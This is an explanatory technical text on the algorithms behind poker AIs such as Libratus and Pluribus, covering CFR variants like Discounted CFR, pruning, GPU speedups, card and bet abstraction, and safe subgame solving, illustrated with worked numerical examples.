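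CFR+ recovers slowly from very costly mistakes. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000 chips. On the first iteration, the player picks each with probability 1/3 and loses 333,333 chips on average. Her regrets are then 333,333 for the first action and 333,334 for the second. The third action's regret is negative, so CFR+ sets it to zero and she stops playing that action. She now plays the first two about equally often, and each further iteration changes their regrets by only about half a chip. CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the second action.

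This number can be worked out by hand. The gap between the two totals grows by exactly 1 per iteration, while the sum of their squares stays nearly constant. When the first total reaches zero, the second must be about 333,333 × √2 = 471,404. The gap then equals the second total, so reaching it takes about that many iterations.

Linear CFR gives iteration t a weight of t in the regrets as well as in the average strategy. The gap then grows by t on iteration t. Since 1 + 2 + … + 970 is about 471,000, Linear CFR settles on the best action after 970 iterations.

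One might expect Linear CFR with a floor at zero to be better still, but it did worse than either method alone. Brown and Sandholm therefore looked for a gentler mixture, Discounted CFR, which multiplies the stored values on each iteration t by these factors:

- positive regrets by t^α / (t^α + 1)
- negative regrets by t^β / (t^β + 1)
- the running total for the average strategy by (t / (t + 1))^γ

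The recommended settings are α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2. Setting all three to 1 gives Linear CFR. The table shows the share of each stored value that each method keeps at iteration 100. For CFR+, it uses Brown and Sandholm's version, which weights iteration t by t² in the average.

| Method | Positive regret kept | Negative regret kept | Past strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
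| CFR+ | 100% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Linear CFR | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Discounted CFR | 99.9% | 50% | 98.0% |

The tests used four no-limit subgames that Libratus had faced, with two or three bet sizes allowed at each decision. Two began at the third betting round and two at the fourth. In each pair, one subgame had a pot of $500 and the other a pot of several thousand dollars. Each player started the hand with $20,000. Mistakes can be larger relative to a small pot, because a player can lose $20,000 trying to win $500.

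Linear CFR did especially well with small pots, though CFR+ seemed to overtake it in very long runs. Discounted CFR matched or beat CFR+ in every test, usually beating it by a factor of two or three. In five-card Goofspiel, which has no disastrous moves, Discounted CFR and CFR+ tied and Linear CFR did poorly. The gain thus depends on how bad a player's mistakes can be, and no-limit poker allows many disastrous ones.

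### Why the floor fails under sampling

CFR+ cannot simply replace the sampling methods that programs use for no-limit blueprints. Brown and Sandholm, citing a 2017 thesis by Neil Burch, report that its floor and weighted average bring no improvement when the program samples the tree. Sampling noise is the likely reason, although they do not give one.

Suppose an action is slightly bad, with a true regret of −0.1 per iteration, but sampling returns +1 or −1.2 with equal probability. In plain MCCFR, the good and bad draws largely cancel, so after 1,000 iterations the total regret is near −100 and the program has stopped playing the action. With a floor, good draws still raise the total, but bad draws cannot push it below zero. The total then hovers around 5 or 6 however long the program runs, and the program keeps returning to the action.

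Linear weighting avoids this problem because it multiplies good and bad draws from the same iteration by the same number, so the weighted total still has the right average. Uneven weights make the total noisier, but only by a factor of 2/√3, about 15 percent.

Each sampled iteration visits only a small part of the game tree, so Brown and Sandholm discounted once per 10 million visited nodes instead of once per iteration. Averaged over 100 runs, this beat plain MCCFR in both final-round subgames, and by more in the small-pot subgame. Pluribus later used linear weighting for the early part of its blueprint computation.

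### Pruning

A program can also save work by pruning, which means skipping parts of the tree. If an action has a regret of −1,000 chips and no iteration can raise that regret by more than 10, regret matching will not choose the action for at least 100 iterations, so the program can skip everything below it until then. A sampling program can skip such actions on most iterations and check them occasionally in case they have improved. Brown and Sandholm report that pruning can cut both computation and memory by more than a factor of ten in some games. For Libratus, they report a threefold speedup.

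In Libratus, pruning also made a coarse grouping of hands work almost as well as a finer one. The program computed its blueprint on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that allows only a few bet sizes and groups similar hands, with one shared strategy per group. Suppose a group on the last betting round contains one hand that the player would have folded at the start and another that she would have played. Counterfactual values leave out her own earlier choices, so plain CFR keeps adjusting the shared strategy to suit both hands. Once the program prunes the actions that would have kept the first hand in play, only the second hand affects the shared strategy.

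Pruning needs regrets that become very negative, so it doesn't work with CFR+. Discounted CFR with its usual settings is little better suited to pruning, because it halves negative regrets on every iteration. An action that loses 1 chip per iteration ends up with a regret of about −2 and stays there. Setting the discount parameter β to 0.5 lets negative regrets keep becoming more negative. That change made little difference to convergence in the hold'em subgames, but slowed it noticeably in Goofspiel.

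### Predicted, learned and scheduled updates

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, added a forecast to CFR+. Before choosing its next strategy, the program assumes that the next regrets will equal the latest ones:

next probability of a at I is proportional to max(Qₜ(I, a) + rₜ(I, a), 0)

Predictive CFR+ uses the forecast for one strategy and then discards it, so an iteration takes almost the same amount of computation as before. The method was tested on 18 small and medium-sized games. In Battleship and a pursuit game, its distance from equilibrium after 500 iterations was between a thousand and a million times smaller than that of any rival. In Goofspiel, it was three to ten times smaller.

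Little of this carried over to hold'em. On a final-round subgame from the Libratus match, predictive CFR+ did about as well as CFR+ and worse than Discounted CFR. Discounted CFR also did best in Leduc hold'em, although predictive CFR+ was fastest in tiny Kuhn poker. Farina and colleagues found that the forecasts' average error in the hold'em subgame was about a hundred times that in Goofspiel.

Other researchers have tried to improve the discount factors with Dynamic Discounted CFR, which trains a neural network on four small games to adjust α, β and γ as a run proceeds. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, 2024) reports that the training took 24 hours on 200 cores. Those 4,800 core hours are more than a third of what Pluribus used before play.

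Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with a fixed schedule that takes fewer than 15 lines of code. With γ = 2, the factor for past strategies reaches 0.9 at iteration 19, so later iterations reduce their weight in the average only slightly. Their schedule starts γ at around 30 and lowers it gradually, which keeps the factor well below 1 for hundreds of iterations. They designed the schedules using three small games and tested them on 17, including large poker games. For the same running time, the scheduled methods came closer to equilibrium, by several orders of magnitude in many of the games.

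In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for new variants with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the highest-scoring versions. Starting from CFR+, it produced a variant that, after 1,000 iterations, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 small games.

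Some of the new code helped little outside the four games used in the search. Removing one component, which tracks how much the regrets fluctuate, typically made exploitability seven times higher on those four games but only 7 percent higher on the other fourteen. Li and colleagues then reduced the program to three ideas: a forecast, faster forgetting of negative regrets, and no averaging for the first 500 iterations. The simpler version did about six times worse on the four search games and slightly better on the rest. The fixed delay of 500 iterations may partly reflect the length of the test runs, which was 1,000 iterations. All of the games are far smaller than hold'em.

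### Faster iterations on the same game

Comparing methods by iteration count ignores how long each iteration takes. Brown and Sandholm tried replacing regret matching with a rule called NormalHedge, which needed fewer iterations in two of the four subgames. But each iteration took five times as long, so it was slower overall. A program can also save time by carrying out the same update rule faster.

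Graphics processors (GPUs) were long a poor fit for CFR. They are fast when they apply one operation to many numbers at once, whereas CFR traverses a game tree in small steps that depend on each other. *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim, 2024) rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations. On large games, this version ran up to 204 times faster than the C++ code in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games, but on small games it ran up to 85 times slower. OpenSpiel is not built for speed, however, and better CPU programs could still beat the GPU version.

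*GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses the fact that only the numbers in the game tree change from one iteration to the next. The program lays out the tree in flat lists once, then processes all nodes at the same depth together. In a hold'em subgame with 433,610 states that starts at the third betting round, this cut the operations per iteration from 1,742 to 96. The GPU records the sequence of operations once and replays it with a single command, and each iteration takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

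Across eight games, the program was 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier GPU version. On the four largest games, it was 14 to 258 times faster than LiteEFG, a fast single-threaded CPU program. Much of the gain came from the new layout, since the same code running on eight CPU threads without a GPU beat the earlier GPU version on every game.

The advantage grew with the size of the game, but the hold'em subgame was the largest game tested. The program keeps the whole tree in memory, using about 570 bytes per state. At that rate, the ten-group version of limit hold'em that Zinkevich and colleagues solved in 2007 would need about 940 terabytes. The method is therefore better suited to solving subgames during play than to computing blueprints for whole games.

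CPU programs have also improved. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports exploitability about one-seventh that of PokerRL, an established poker solver, after the same running time on a small final-round subgame.

### Theory and practice

These variants have weaker proven guarantees than plain CFR. The bound is worse by a factor of 2 for CFR+, about 1.15 for Linear CFR, and another constant for Discounted CFR. All of them guarantee only that the error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. Methods known since the early 2000s have error that shrinks as 1/T, so a tenfold smaller error takes ten times as many iterations instead of a hundred. In practice, CFR+ usually beats those methods and often converges faster than 1/T. There are exceptions, and Brown and Sandholm found one in a game with only two actions per player.

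Theorists have been narrowing this gap. *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* (2024) presents an algorithm related to CFR+ that matches the best proven convergence rate for games with many decisions. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves a 1/T rate for a variant of predictive regret matching. It extends part of the analysis to CFR, but only for games with an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability. Even Kuhn poker does not meet this condition, because the first player never bets the queen in equilibrium.

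Taking turns remains largely unexplained too. Its benefit seems to depend on adding information about the other player's newest strategy to the stored regrets, though a common view is that it works like a forecast because the second player sees that strategy. Li and Huang tested this view on a family of two-by-two games by giving a predictive method the same information but having it discard the information after each iteration. Its distance from equilibrium was 5 to 154 times larger.

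Researchers have also studied last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategy itself approaches equilibrium, so the program doesn't need an average. This would halve the memory needed, as it did for Cepheus. But CFR+ isn't guaranteed to converge this way, and in some games its current strategy cycles while the average converges. They have proved last-iterate convergence for modified versions of regret matching. In one case the error shrinks by a constant factor with each iteration, though only under a technical condition.

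The gap between the proven bound and measured exploitability is even wider for Cepheus than in the 2007 experiments. For 1,579 iterations on limit hold'em, the bound that Tammelin and colleagues proved is roughly 6 × 10¹³ big blinds per hand, while the measured exploitability was about 0.001. The bound also covers only the average strategy, which Cepheus does not play, so the evidence that Cepheus is nearly unbeatable comes from computing its exploitability directly.

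## What is saved, and what is lost, by grouping similar hands and bets?

No machine can store a full strategy for no-limit hold'em, so programs solve an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that groups similar hands and bets, and then use the resulting strategy in the real game. This makes the computation feasible, but the strategy is an equilibrium only of the smaller game.

### Merging hands without loss

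Merging equivalent suits costs nothing. The 169 distinct starting hands are 13 pairs, 78 hands with two ranks in the same suit and 78 with two ranks in different suits. Once shared cards appear, a program can merge two situations only if the same swap of suits turns all the cards of one into those of the other. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, give the number of distinct situations that remain on each round:

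| Betting round | Card combinations a player can see | After merging equivalent suits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,326 | 169 | 7.8 times |
| 2 | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 20.2 times |
| 3 | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 22.1 times |
| 4 | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 23.1 times |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to relabel four suits, so merging hands that differ only in their suit labels can save at most a factor of 24. Any further saving requires treating hands of different value as if they were the same.

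### Measuring how similar two hands are

The simplest measure of a hand is its average strength, such as its chance of beating a random opposing hand once all the shared cards are out. But an average doesn't show how much the hand's strength may change. Suppose hand A has a strength of 0.5 whatever card comes next, hand B is equally likely to move to 0.4 or 0.6, and hand C is equally likely to move to 0 or 1. All three average 0.5, but a player with C will soon know whether to bet heavily or give up, so she should play it differently.

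One remedy is to average the square of the strength, which gives 0.25 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.5 for C. Johanson and colleagues tested limit programs, some of which ranked hands by this average and split the ranking into equal groups.

Earth mover's distance compares the whole distributions. It treats each one as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other:

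distance = minimum of the sum over all moves of (amount moved × distance moved)

Turning A into B means moving half the earth down by 0.1 and half up by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. The distance from A to C is 0.5, and from B to C it is 0.4, so A and B should be grouped together without C. A measure based only on how much the distributions overlap would put all three pairs equally far apart, because no two of these hands share a possible future strength.

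The program then forms the groups with k-means clustering. It starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns each hand to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of the hands assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2014) introduced a method that combines future potential with this distance, and Pluribus used a version of it during play.

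### Forgetting earlier cards

The ten-group program from the 2007 experiments kept a record of the hand's group in every earlier round. By the last round it had 10,000 sequences of groups, but only ten groups for the current hand. A program that discards the earlier groups can sort current hands into 10,000 groups instead. Game theorists call discarding this information imperfect recall, and both Libratus and the competition winners before it relied on it.

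The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium assumes that players remember what they have seen. In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues (2009) note that without this assumption, some algorithms lose their guarantees and others are no longer well defined.

Forgetting earlier rounds can also discard too much information. On the last round there are no cards to come, so a method that ignores the past can compare hands only by how often they win, tie and lose against the possible opposing hands. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 20,687 different combinations of these rates, so such a method can use at most that many groups. Adding the same kind of information from earlier rounds raises the count to 638,585,633. On the third round, the count rises from 2.3 million to 42 million.

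Libratus had 1.25 million groups on the last round, far above the ceiling of 20,687 for a program that discards all history. Its grouping must therefore have used some other information, although Fu and colleagues list it among the programs that discard all history. Pluribus formed the groups for its search separately for each set of the first three shared cards, so it did not discard all history either.

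Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KrwEmd*, built a clustering method that keeps some history. It measures the earth mover's distance between two hands' chances of losing, tying and winning on each round so far, then adds these distances with chosen weights:

distance = w₀ × (distance on this round) + w₁ × (distance one round ago) + …

Fu and colleagues tested their method on a small limit game with a 40-card deck and three betting rounds. With 396 groups on the last round for every method, theirs produced less exploitable strategies than grouping by average strength or the 2014 method, under all four sets of weights they tried. It did best when the current round counted 16 times as much as the first. Clustering took 341 seconds, compared with 1,428 for the 2014 method, which they stopped before it had converged. They plot the reduction in exploitability but don't report its size, and the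 game's last round has only 62,020 distinct hands, so it is hard to say how much hold'em programs would benefit.

A neural network can instead learn its own representation of hands. According to Fu and colleagues, programs that do this had not surpassed Libratus by 2025. They think one reason is that the network has to learn at the same time, and from the same results, both what hands are worth and how to play them.

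### Why Pluribus could use coarser groups

Libratus and Pluribus made very different choices. The table shows how many distinct hands, after merging suits, shared one strategy on average in each program's blueprint:

| Betting round | Libratus: groups | Hands per group | Pluribus: groups | Hands per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no grouping | 1 | no grouping | 1 |
| 2 | no grouping | 1 | 200 | 6,434 |
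| 3 | 2.5 million | 22 | 200 | about 276,000 |
| 4 | 1.25 million | about 1,900 | 200 | about 12 million |

Pluribus followed its blueprint only on the first round, where the blueprint kept all 169 hands separate. It therefore never played a strategy that treats 12 million hands alike, which would have been terrible to play. From the second round on, it searched for a new strategy during play, keeping every hand distinct on the current round and sorting hands into 500 groups on each later round. Libratus usually followed its blueprint for the first two rounds, so its blueprint needed fine distinctions on both.

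The 200 groups influenced play mainly through estimates of what might happen later in the hand. These estimates average over many possible cards, so errors that would ruin a decision about one particular hand can do little harm to them. Pruning also helped because it let each group's strategy fit the hands a good player would still be holding.

Memory limits also left little room for more hand groups in Pluribus. Its self-play reached 413,507,309 different betting sequences, and it stored each regret in four bytes. With 200 groups, that comes to about 330 gigabytes, which is consistent with the reported use of less than 512 gigabytes. With 1.25 million groups, the same sequences would need about 2,000 terabytes. Brown and Sandholm expected a finer blueprint to play better, but they wanted a compressed copy to fit on a machine with 128 gigabytes during play.

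### Allowing fewer bet sizes

Bet sizes add possibilities even faster than hands do. If players raise four times in a row in one betting round, two allowed sizes give 2⁴ = 16 sequences, and fourteen give 14⁴ = 38,416.

Pluribus's blueprint allowed between one and fourteen raise sizes at each decision, set as fractions of the pot, with the most options on the first round. On the last two rounds, the first raise could be half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's chips, and later raises could only be the whole pot or all the player's chips. Brown and Sandholm picked the sizes by hand from those that earlier versions of the program had used often. In *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, they write that it is hard to know which bets matter before solving the game, but the game is too large to solve without leaving some out.

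Opponents can still bet any amount. A bet of a size that the abstraction left out is called an off-tree action, and the simplest response is to round it to a size that the abstraction includes. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the program has strategies for bets of 100 and 200, and an opponent bets 150. A bluff of this size wins 100 when the program folds and loses 150 when it calls, so it breaks even if the program calls 100/250 = 40 percent of the time. The break-even rates are 50 percent for a bet of 100 and 33 percent for a bet of 200.

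*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a program in the 2007 competition that rounded each bet to whichever size was closer as a ratio. With sizes of 100 and 200 chips, this rule treats 150 as 200, since 200/150 is less than 150/100. The rule starts rounding up at about 141 chips, and an opponent who knows that can bluff with 142. The program then calls only a third of the time, as if facing 200, so the bluff earns 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 142 = 19 chips on average instead of breaking even.

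Pseudo-harmonic mapping, which Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2013, rounds at random to avoid this. Let x be the actual bet, A the allowed size below it and B the allowed size above it, all as fractions of the pot:

probability of rounding down to A = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

For the bet of 150, A = 1, B = 2 and x = 1.5, so the probability is (0.5 × 2) / (1 × 2.5) = 0.4. The program treats the bet as 100 with probability 0.4 and as 200 with probability 0.6. It therefore calls 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 40 percent of the time, which is the rate at which the bluff breaks even. Bluffs of any other size between 100 and 200 also break even.

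But rounding leaves the program with the wrong pot size. After it calls a bet of 150, the pot holds 400 chips, but the program plays as if it held 300 or 500. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which they left out of the abstraction. With the best rounding method, the strategy was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, compared with 119 when the program solved a new subgame that included the actual bet. Pluribus still rounded bets in the first betting round if they were within $100 of an allowed size or if more than four players remained in the hand.

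### When a finer abstraction plays worse

It seems obvious that a larger abstraction, being closer to the real game, should give a better strategy. Waugh and colleagues showed that it may not. They used Leduc hold'em, the six-card game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, which is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In the limit version, they varied which private cards the players could tell apart. In the no-limit version, they varied the bet sizes. Both players had the same abstraction in each case:

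| Game | What the abstraction allows | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | no ranks told apart | 755.8 |
| Limit | kings told apart from the rest | 272.2 |
| Limit | all three ranks told apart | 359.9 |
| No-limit | all-in bets only | 238.0 |
| No-limit | pot-sized and all-in | 373.3 |
| No-limit | half-pot, pot-sized and all-in | 185.4 |
| No-limit | half-pot, pot-sized, double-pot and all-in | 94.0 |

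Telling jacks from queens made the limit strategy worse, as did adding a pot-sized bet to the no-limit one.

A game with one move each shows how this can happen. The row player picks A or B, the column player picks a, b, c or d, and the table gives the row player's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an abstraction leaves the row player only B and the column player only c. The solution is B, which wins at least 5 in the real game. If the abstraction also includes A, the solution becomes A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins only 5. This solution exploits an opponent who cannot play d, so it may win nothing in the real game, where d is available.

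Refining a player's abstraction is safe when the opponent has no abstraction. The solver then finds the player's best worst-case result against every possible reply, and having more strategies to choose from can't lower that result. In limit Leduc hold'em, a player who could not tell private ranks apart was exploitable for only 219.3 when solved against an unabstracted opponent. A player with no abstraction was exploitable for 459.5 when solved against an opponent who could not tell private ranks apart. But in large games, representing even one player in full takes too much memory.

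An abstract game may also have many equilibria, some much worse than others in the real game. In one case the solver found an equilibrium exploitable for 345.7, while another equilibrium of the same abstract game was exploitable for 232.9. But the choice of equilibrium does not explain the limit results in the table, because even the best equilibrium of the abstract game that distinguishes all three ranks was exploitable for 357.7.

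### Abstract strategies in full hold'em

In full two-player limit hold'em, however, Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands at several sizes, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies in all four, though with diminishing returns. The University of Alberta's competition programs also improved steadily over four years as their abstractions grew. Still, the seven programs tested from the 2010 competition were exploitable for between 135 and 422 mbb/g.

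More computation on a fixed abstraction could make a strategy more exploitable in the real game. When CFR ran on two abstractions of equal size, real-game exploitability dropped quickly at first, then rose slowly over billions of iterations, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Distorting the abstract game before solving it sometimes helped. Adding 7 percent to the winner's payoff reduced real-game exploitability from 235 to 227 mbb/g. The equilibrium of an abstract game is therefore not necessarily the best strategy that the abstraction can express.

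In no-limit, the losses were far larger. Lisý and Bowling measured them with local best response, their simple opponent with access to the program's strategy. They tested four competition programs, along with a program that grouped no hands but had only pot-sized and all-in bets in its abstraction. The table shows how much local best response won, in mbb/g, depending on the bets it could make:

| Bets available | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program without card grouping |
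|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The competition programs almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets in their abstractions, so they rarely had to round bets in the second row. They still lost thousands of mbb/g, and Lisý and Bowling attribute most of that loss to card grouping.

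These lower bounds are sometimes loose because local best response tends to bet too much too early. When it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won only 619 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013, about an eighth of what it won when it waited until later rounds to use them. It also lost 536 mbb/g to the program without card grouping, although a perfect opponent restricted to the same bets would have won 90 mbb/g.

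That program's weakness was that it considered too few bet sizes. When local best response could use sizes outside the abstraction, it won 2,403 mbb/g, and rounding those bets at random reduced this only to about 1,981. Keeping every hand distinct had used up the memory that more bet sizes would have needed. Lisý and Bowling concluded that programs would need a substantially different approach to come close to equilibrium in the full no-limit game.

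## Why did Libratus need a supercomputer?

Lisý and Bowling's tests had shown how weak a purely precomputed no-limit strategy could be. Libratus used a precomputed strategy only for the early part of each hand. It had three modules, which all ran on the Bridges supercomputer. The first computed the precomputed strategy, called the blueprint, before the match against professionals in January 2017. The second computed a finer strategy for the current subgame during play, which replaced the blueprint from the third betting round on. Overnight, the third added responses to bet sizes that opponents had used but the blueprint lacked.

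### A blueprint for the first two rounds

Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the abstraction reduced the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹². Most of the detail, in both bet sizes and hands, went into the first two rounds, where Libratus played the blueprint directly. In the last two rounds, the blueprint only supplied estimates of each hand's value.

Brown and Sandholm took most of the bet sizes from those earlier top programs had often used, and an optimization algorithm chose the sizes for the first few actions of a hand. The abstraction included more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because a program can choose its own bets but has to respond to any bet it faces. Sandholm and Brown said in an online question session (*Science AMA Series*, 2017) that Libratus could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. People typically bet between half the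 pot and the whole pot.

For about the first half of the blueprint computation, Libratus used ordinary external sampling, and after that it added pruning. If an action's regret R was below a threshold C, the program explored it with

probability = K / (K + C − R)

where K is a positive constant. An action right at the threshold is always explored, and one that is 9K below it is explored one time in ten. A minimum probability ensured that no action disappeared for good.

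The computation used 196 of the separate computers, or nodes, that make up Bridges. Each node had 128 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 25 terabytes.

### Why solving a subgame alone can backfire

The obvious way to improve on the blueprint during play is called unsafe subgame solving. The program assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, works out how likely each possible set of private cards is, and solves the rest of the hand from there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show how this can go wrong.

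A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. If she plays instead, the second player guesses how it landed. She loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong. He can also forfeit, but he never should, because that gives her a dollar too.

Suppose that in the blueprint she plays three-quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. When she plays, the coin is heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60 percent. Unsafe solving treats this number as fixed, so it has him guess heads every time. But she can depart from the blueprint by selling whenever the coin is heads and playing whenever it is tails, which wins her an average of 1/2 × 50 + 1/2 × 100 = 75 cents. His blueprint strategy was to guess heads half the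 time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit otherwise. It would have lost at most 50 cents on average, so the search made him easier to exploit.

His best strategy is to guess heads 25 percent of the time. Playing then earns her an average of 50 cents with heads and loses her an average of 50 cents with tails, the same as selling, so she averages zero overall. If tails sold for a profit instead of heads, he should guess heads 75 percent of the time. The guessing subgame would be the same in both cases, so he cannot find the right strategy from it alone.

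### Safe subgame solving

A safe method ensures that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. It does this by solving an augmented subgame, where the opponent first chooses, for each hand she might hold, either to enter the subgame or to take a fixed payoff. In the simplest version, called resolving, that payoff is the most the hand could earn against the blueprint.

In Coin Toss, the fixed payoffs are zero with heads and 50 cents with tails. If he always guessed heads, she would enter with tails and win a dollar, so the solver searches for a better strategy. He can always limit her to the fixed payoffs by playing the blueprint, so the solution is never worse than the blueprint. The method avoids the weak point of unsafe solving because it makes no assumption about how often she enters with each side of the coin.

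Resolving may not improve anything, however, because the blueprint itself, including its pointless forfeits, is one solution of the augmented subgame. A method called Maxmargin instead maximizes the smallest improvement across all the opponent's hands. In Coin Toss, its strategy is to guess heads 62.5 percent of the time, so playing earns the opponent 25 cents less than before, whichever side the coin shows.

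Half of that effort is wasted, because she would sell the coin anyway if it were heads. Libratus raised the fixed payoff for each hand by the amount the opponent must have given up by mistake to reach the subgame with that hand. With heads, she gives up 50 cents by playing instead of selling, so the fixed payoff rises from zero to 50 cents. With Maxmargin, he then guesses heads only half the time, which protects him better against tails. Brown and Sandholm give the hold'em example of a seven and a two of different suits, which a player should fold at once. A strategy can let such a hand earn slightly more in a late subgame, as long as folding it at the start is still better. If several subgames can follow from the same mistake, the increase has to be divided among them, or the total could exceed what the mistake cost.

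Libratus also based the fixed payoffs on an estimate of what each of the opponent's hands would earn if Libratus played the subgame as well as possible, rather than on what the hand could earn against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the exact values are 50 cents with heads and −50 cents with tails. Guessing heads 25 percent of the time is the only strategy that keeps the opponent from earning more than these amounts, so the solver finds the best strategy.

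| Method | How often he guesses heads | Most she can earn on average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | 50 cents |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 75 cents |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5 cents |
| Maxmargin, allowing for her mistakes | 50% | 25 cents |
| Maxmargin with exact values | 25% | 0 cents |

Nobody knows the exact values in poker. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within D of the true value, the resulting strategy is exploitable for at most 2D more than the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. This guarantee is weaker than the original because bad estimates could make the result worse than the blueprint.

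But a coarse abstraction can yield value estimates that are much better than its strategies. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02 percent the size of the full game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategies by 112 mbb/g in one seat and 21 mbb/g in the other. Yet the abstraction's estimate of the second player's average winnings at equilibrium was 35 mbb/g, close to the true figure of about 37.

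When a hand first reached the third round, Libratus used unsafe solving once, because this method needs less precomputed information and often works well. It used safe solving for every later subgame in the hand.

### Tests on smaller games

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds, which are small enough to calculate exploitability. Players could choose between two bet sizes, and the program solved one subgame on reaching the final round. The last row of the table combines estimated values with the allowance for mistakes:

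| Exploitability (mbb/g) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Maxmargin | 43.4 | 19.5 | 234 |
| Safe solving with both changes | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

(An early version of the 2017 paper prints the values for the small game ten times lower, but the ratios are the same.)

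Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three games. Unsafe solving did even better in the small game, but its effect in the large game depended on the blueprint. With a blueprint that used 2,000 card groups, it reduced exploitability from 165 mbb/g to 38. With a better blueprint that used 30,000 groups, it raised exploitability almost tenfold, from 41 mbb/g to 397.

The last row also includes a correction for uncertain estimates. Suppose the opponent's fixed payoffs are 1 with one hand and 10 with another. One strategy holds her to 0.99 and 9.99, and another holds her to 1.01 and 0. Maxmargin picks the first because the second lets one hand earn 0.01 too much. If the estimates could easily be off by more than 0.01, the second is clearly better. Brown and Sandholm therefore treated each fixed payoff as a random number centered on the estimate. In the large two-round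 game, estimated values alone gave an exploitability of 30, worse than Maxmargin, and this correction reduced it to 10.5.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) points out that an augmented subgame typically has infinitely many solutions, some much better than others in the full game. If the opponent would rather take the fixed payoff with a certain hand, a solution need not play well against that hand, even though she may still reach the subgame with it in the real game. Kubíček and colleagues therefore made the opponent enter with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, in proportion to how often she would reach the subgame with it under the blueprint. This kept the guarantee and in some cases cut exploitability by more than half. They tested it on Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, but not on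 Texas hold'em. Unsafe solving again did well with poor blueprints and worse as the blueprints improved.

### A new subgame for every bet

Subgame solving also handles off-tree actions, which are actions the abstraction leaves out. If an opponent bet 150 chips and the abstraction had only 100 and 200, Libratus could build a new subgame that started with the bet of 150. For each hand the opponent might hold, the fixed payoff was the most the opponent could have earned with a bet that the abstraction did include. The opponent therefore gained little or nothing by choosing an unusual size. If the opponent made another such bet later in the game, Libratus repeated the process, which is called nested subgame solving. In practice, it solved a new subgame after every opposing bet from the third round on.

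In the test with one of three bet sizes missing from the abstraction, safe nested solving cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb/g with rounding to 119. Unsafe nested solving came close, at 148, so most of the gain in this game came from computing a response to the actual bet. But unsafe solving has to start one step earlier, because the blueprint doesn't specify which hands would make a bet that isn't in the abstraction. It therefore also has to recompute the responses to all the other bets.

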